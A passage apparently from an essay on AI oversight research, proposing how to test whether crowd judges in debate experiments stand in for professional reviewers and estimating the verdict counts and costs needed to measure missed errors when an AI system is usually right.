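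*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that most research on human oversight either tests people on artificial checking tasks or discusses the subject in the abstract, and that both approaches are disconnected from what overseers do at work. Debate experiments fall into the first group.

### How to find out

Experimenters could test whether crowd judges can substitute for real overseers by giving the same debate transcripts to crowd judges and to people who review AI output for a living. If both groups make similar mistakes on similar questions, crowd judges are a reasonable substitute for that kind of reviewer. If the professionals are more accurate, experimenters would still need to find out whether they know more or try harder, perhaps by offering half of each group a bonus for accuracy.

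Testing the effect of rare mistakes is more expensive. Judges would need to know which answer the AI system had given, and that answer would have to be right nearly every time. The experimenter needs about 76 wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 12% to 30%, as in the mammogram study. If half the answers are wrong, that takes about 150 verdicts per condition, or roughly $800 at the $5.40 per judgement that Khan and colleagues paid. If 5% are wrong, it takes about 1,500 verdicts and $8,200 per condition, and if 1% are wrong, 7,600 verdicts and $41,000.

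Many research groups could afford the 5% version. Each judge would have to review a long run of cases, because someone who sees only ten has no time to get used to the AI system being right.
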